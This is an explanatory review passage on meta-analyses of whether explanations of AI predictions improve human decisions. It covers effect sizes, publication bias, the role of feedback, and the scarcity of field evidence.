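In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants learned from experience how far to trust a model only when the experimenters told them the right answers. Without that feedback, a model that had been wrong in every earlier conversation was as persuasive as one that had always been right. Arguments for true claims were more persuasive than arguments for false ones only in back-and-forth conversation, and only with people who were already confident of the right answer.

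## What meta-analyses of the experiments find

Heat maps helped factory inspectors, written rationales helped students with law-school questions, and many other explanations made no clear difference. A meta-analysis combines such results into one average. The experiments measure different things, so researchers first convert each result to a common scale, the standardised effect size. The usual version is Hedges' g:

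g = J · (average score with explanations − average score without) / s,

where s is the standard deviation of participants' scores and J is a correction, slightly below 1, for small groups. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment with meals, people scored 74% with explanations and 68% with predictions alone, and s was about 11.8 points, so g was 0.50. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The pooled effect is a weighted average,

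pooled g = Σ wᵢgᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = 1 / (vᵢ + τ²).

Here vᵢ is the uncertainty of experiment i, which shrinks as the number of participants grows, and τ² measures how much the true effect varies between experiments.

### Separating explanations from advice

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, pooled nine articles. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, repeated the exercise with 27. Both compared people who saw explained predictions with people who had no model, and separately with people who saw predictions alone:

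| Explained predictions compared with | Schemmer and colleagues (95% interval) | Haag (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| Predictions alone | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

Nearly all of the benefit therefore comes from the prediction. In the experiments that Schemmer and colleagues pooled, the standard deviation of accuracy among people who saw only predictions was between 5 and 11 percentage points. With that spread, Haag's effect of 0.09 standard deviations is a gain of between half a percentage point and one percentage point.

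The earlier estimate rests on 11 comparisons with 999 people, and some of the groups were very small. The largest effect, 1.36, came from 15 people with explanations and a control group of eight. Schemmer and colleagues also counted confidence scores as explanations, so two of the 11 comparisons tested confidence scores, although leaving them out would move the average only to about 0.09. They excluded the experiment by Bansal and colleagues from this comparison because everyone in it who saw predictions also saw the model's confidence, so by their definition it had no control group without explanations. Haag, in contrast, accepted predictions with confidence scores as a control condition.

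An average effect near zero can hide differences between experiments and tasks. Schemmer and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a new experiment could lie between −0.59 and 0.74. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan and Marusich (2020) explained each prediction with a short rule listing facts that were enough to determine the model's answer. With 50 people per group, those who saw the rules were 3 points more accurate than those who didn't at predicting incomes, and 4 points less accurate at predicting whether defendants would reoffend.

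Haag's larger collection allows a more precise estimate, but the estimate depends on the quality of the experiments. Haag rated each study's risk of bias by checking, for example, whether the researchers had assigned people to groups at random or excluded participants afterwards. The average effect of explanations over predictions was 0.05 in low-risk studies (−0.04 to 0.14), 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk ones (0.11 to 0.45). Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. The ratings were lenient in one respect, since Haag still called a study low-risk if its only fault was the lack of a published plan.

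The average effect did not differ significantly between kinds of explanation. It was 0.11 for attributions, 0.07 for explanations by example, and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations, which describe a small change to the input that would have changed the prediction.

Haag excluded tasks where people estimate a number, such as the price of an apartment, and experiments where the same person worked under several conditions, such as the brain-scan trial. Also, if an explanation makes people accept more right and more wrong predictions, the gains and losses can cancel, and the average result is then the same as if people had ignored the explanation.

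### People and model against the better of the two

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) asked whether people working with a model do better than both the people alone and the model alone. They screened 5,126 papers and found 106 experiments, in 74 papers, that reported scores for all three. These experiments gave 370 effect sizes.

People with a model did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07). Showing an explanation or a confidence score did not significantly change the second result:

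| What people saw | Number of effects | Result against the better of the two (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| With an explanation | 142 | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) |
| Without an explanation | 228 | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) |
| With a confidence score | 101 | −0.12 (−0.31 to 0.07) |
| Without a confidence score | 269 | −0.29 (−0.50 to −0.08) |

This is weaker evidence about explanations than Haag's, because the rows pool experiments with different tasks and models. Explanations could help in every experiment that used them and still look useless here if researchers tended to add them to tasks where people and models work poorly together.

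Relative skill mattered much more. Where people alone were better than the model, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the model was better, the combination did worse than the model (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong that used the same interface and a model with the same accuracy for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | Model alone | People with the model |
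|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. The model may also have made mistakes on the birds that were easier for people to see.

In almost all of these experiments, the person could only accept or replace the model's answer. One exception let physical therapists correct the features behind a model's assessment of a patient, and the model then produced a new assessment. Together, they were 93% accurate, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the model alone. This is only one experiment, but the therapists applied their knowledge as advocates of explanations intend.

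*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated successor to the 2024 analysis, finds the same overall pattern with newer generative systems included. People working with a model did better than people alone, with an effect size of 0.53 across 1,955 effects. But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the model, with an effect size of −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). That estimate uses only the 171 effects for which researchers had also tested the model alone. The other effects, more than nine tenths of the total, can't show whether the people added anything to the model.

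### Small samples and publication bias

An experiment would need about 1,900 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.09. With 50 people per group, the chance is about 7%, and only an estimate of roughly 0.4 or more would be statistically significant. Any significant benefit found in an experiment that small would therefore exaggerate the true effect at least fourfold.

If journals prefer significant results, these exaggerated estimates get published and the others don't, which is called publication bias. A common test checks whether small experiments report larger effects than big ones. Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign of this in the comparisons with the better of the person or the model alone, but a clear sign in the comparisons with people alone, so their figure of 0.64 is probably too high. They did not correct it because the available corrections can overcorrect.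 Haag found no sign of publication bias, but the larger effects in the riskier studies are still a reason for caution.

Large experiments avoid most of this problem. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025) had 4,302 crowd workers classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal. The workers had no model, a model's prediction, or a prediction with an explanation. Genc, Ahsen and colleagues report that explanations improved performance. If the groups were equal in size, an experiment this large could detect an effect of about 0.1, so the result is compatible with the small average effect Haag found.

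Standardising also introduces a distortion, because the effect size g depends on how many cases each person judges. Suppose an explanation adds 2 points to an accuracy of 70%, and people's true skill varies with a standard deviation of 5 points. Scores vary less by chance when people judge more cases, so g rises from about 0.13 with 10 cases per person to about 0.29 with 100, even though the explanation still adds 2 points.

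### Explanations with feedback

Berger, Burton and colleagues argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) that these averages are too pessimistic because most experiments gave people no chance to learn. The typical experiment had one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right, and the median number of cases was 30. If the model is wrong in a fifth of 30 cases, a participant sees six mistakes and, without feedback, may not recognize them.

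They reanalysed the 370 effects with a method that corrects for publication bias by averaging over many statistical models. The models differ in whether they assume that publication bias distorted the results, that there is an effect at all, and that feedback changes the effect. The method weights each model by how well it accounts for the data. For example, if a model without publication bias estimated an effect of 0.40, a model with it estimated 0.10, and the second had three times the weight, the average would be 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.175.

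These are their estimates of how people with a model compare with the better of the two alone:

| | Without feedback (95% interval) | With feedback (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Experiments with explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

The data favoured an effect of feedback by 21 to 1 in experiments with explanations, but slightly favoured no effect in experiments without them. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the model is.

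The pattern is suggestive, but it rests on ten papers with feedback, none of which compared people who got feedback with people who did not. Only 24 effects combine feedback with explanations, and the interval for those includes zero. Of the 98 effects with feedback, 36 come from the three tasks of Bansal and colleagues, who deliberately chose cases on which the model was about as good as its users. That choice alone makes it easier for people using the model to outperform both the model alone and people alone. Berger and colleagues checked for such confounding by adding other features of the experiments to the analysis one at a time. The direction of the result held each time, but several features acting together could still account for the pattern.

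Experiments that gave every participant feedback test more directly whether feedback makes explanations useful. Bansal and colleagues, Alufaisan and Marusich, and Marusich and colleagues all did this, and none found a clear gain in accuracy from adding explanations to predictions. Feedback may still help people learn when to follow a model. In three datasets with records of each decision, Berger and colleagues found that participants increasingly sided with a better-performing model when they had informative signals about it.

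### Design choices that change the verdict

Whether explanations appear to help can depend on the comparison group. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a preliminary puzzle experiment in which students given the model's answers with explanations were 11.8 percentage points more accurate than students working alone, but 1 point less accurate than those given the answers without explanations. Their accuracy was also about 27 points below the 76% that the experimenters had quoted for the model.

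Comparing people who have a model with people who don't is least informative when the model is far better than its users. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that these users could improve simply by always following the model. Alufaisan and Marusich found that the model's accuracy was the strongest predictor of people's accuracy.

Researchers also set the model's error rate when they pick the test cases, and this can turn a gain into a loss. In the used-car experiment of Mishra and colleagues, the model was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised the share of cases in which people accepted a right prediction or overruled a wrong one by 3.8 points, when people also saw what the model had concluded from each source. But the explanations' effect on acceptance did not differ measurably between right and wrong predictions. If acceptance rose equally for both, it must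 have risen by 7.6 points, because 0.75 × 7.6 − 0.25 × 7.6 = 3.8. The same change in behaviour would have these effects with other models:

| Model's accuracy on the chosen cases | Change in appropriate decisions |
|---|---|
| 95% | +6.8 points |
| 75% | +3.8 points |
| 50% | 0 |
| 40% | −1.5 points |

An experimenter who had picked harder cars could have reached the opposite conclusion about the same explanations. Pooling experiments doesn't remove this problem, because the average effect depends on the error rates that researchers happened to choose.

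Pay matters because checking a model's advice takes effort, and Vasconcelos and colleagues found less overreliance when they offered a larger bonus. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers on decisions that crowd workers made with a model. Of the 88 that described the pay, 47 mentioned both a base payment and a bonus, and most gave no reason for the amounts. Of the 370 effects that Berger and colleagues coded, 141 came from experiments that paid for performance, 88 from experiments that did not, and 141 from papers that did not report whether they did.

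Other studies measure trust instead of accuracy. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a survey in which 97 clinicians gave heat maps high ratings for trust and clarity. The survey did not test whether the maps improved their diagnoses, and Buçinca and colleagues' experiment with meals suggests that such ratings are poor evidence of better decisions. In another study in the review, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans and scored 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

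### Evidence from real use

There is almost no field evidence on whether explanations improve decisions. All 370 effects in the 2024 meta-analysis came from laboratory or online experiments. The factory workers in Senoner and colleagues' study did a task from their own job, but the experiment had them judge a fixed set of photographs.

Medical imaging researchers have rarely tested explanations in practice. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 20 studies of software that reads scans where patients receive care. Fifteen did not mention explanations, three used them only during development, and two showed them to clinicians. None tested whether clinicians understood the explanations or decided differently because of them.

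*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a company blog post by Okoone, describes an experiment on judging proposals, a task somewhat closer to ordinary office work. It reports that evaluators agreed more often with a panel of four experts when they saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject, and that adding a written rationale brought no further improvement.

Explanations could become more or less helpful as people gain experience with a deployed model. A radiologist who uses the same software for a year might learn which heat maps accompany its mistakes, or might stop looking at the heat maps. The pooled experiments provide little evidence on this, because about 90% of their effects come from single-session studies.
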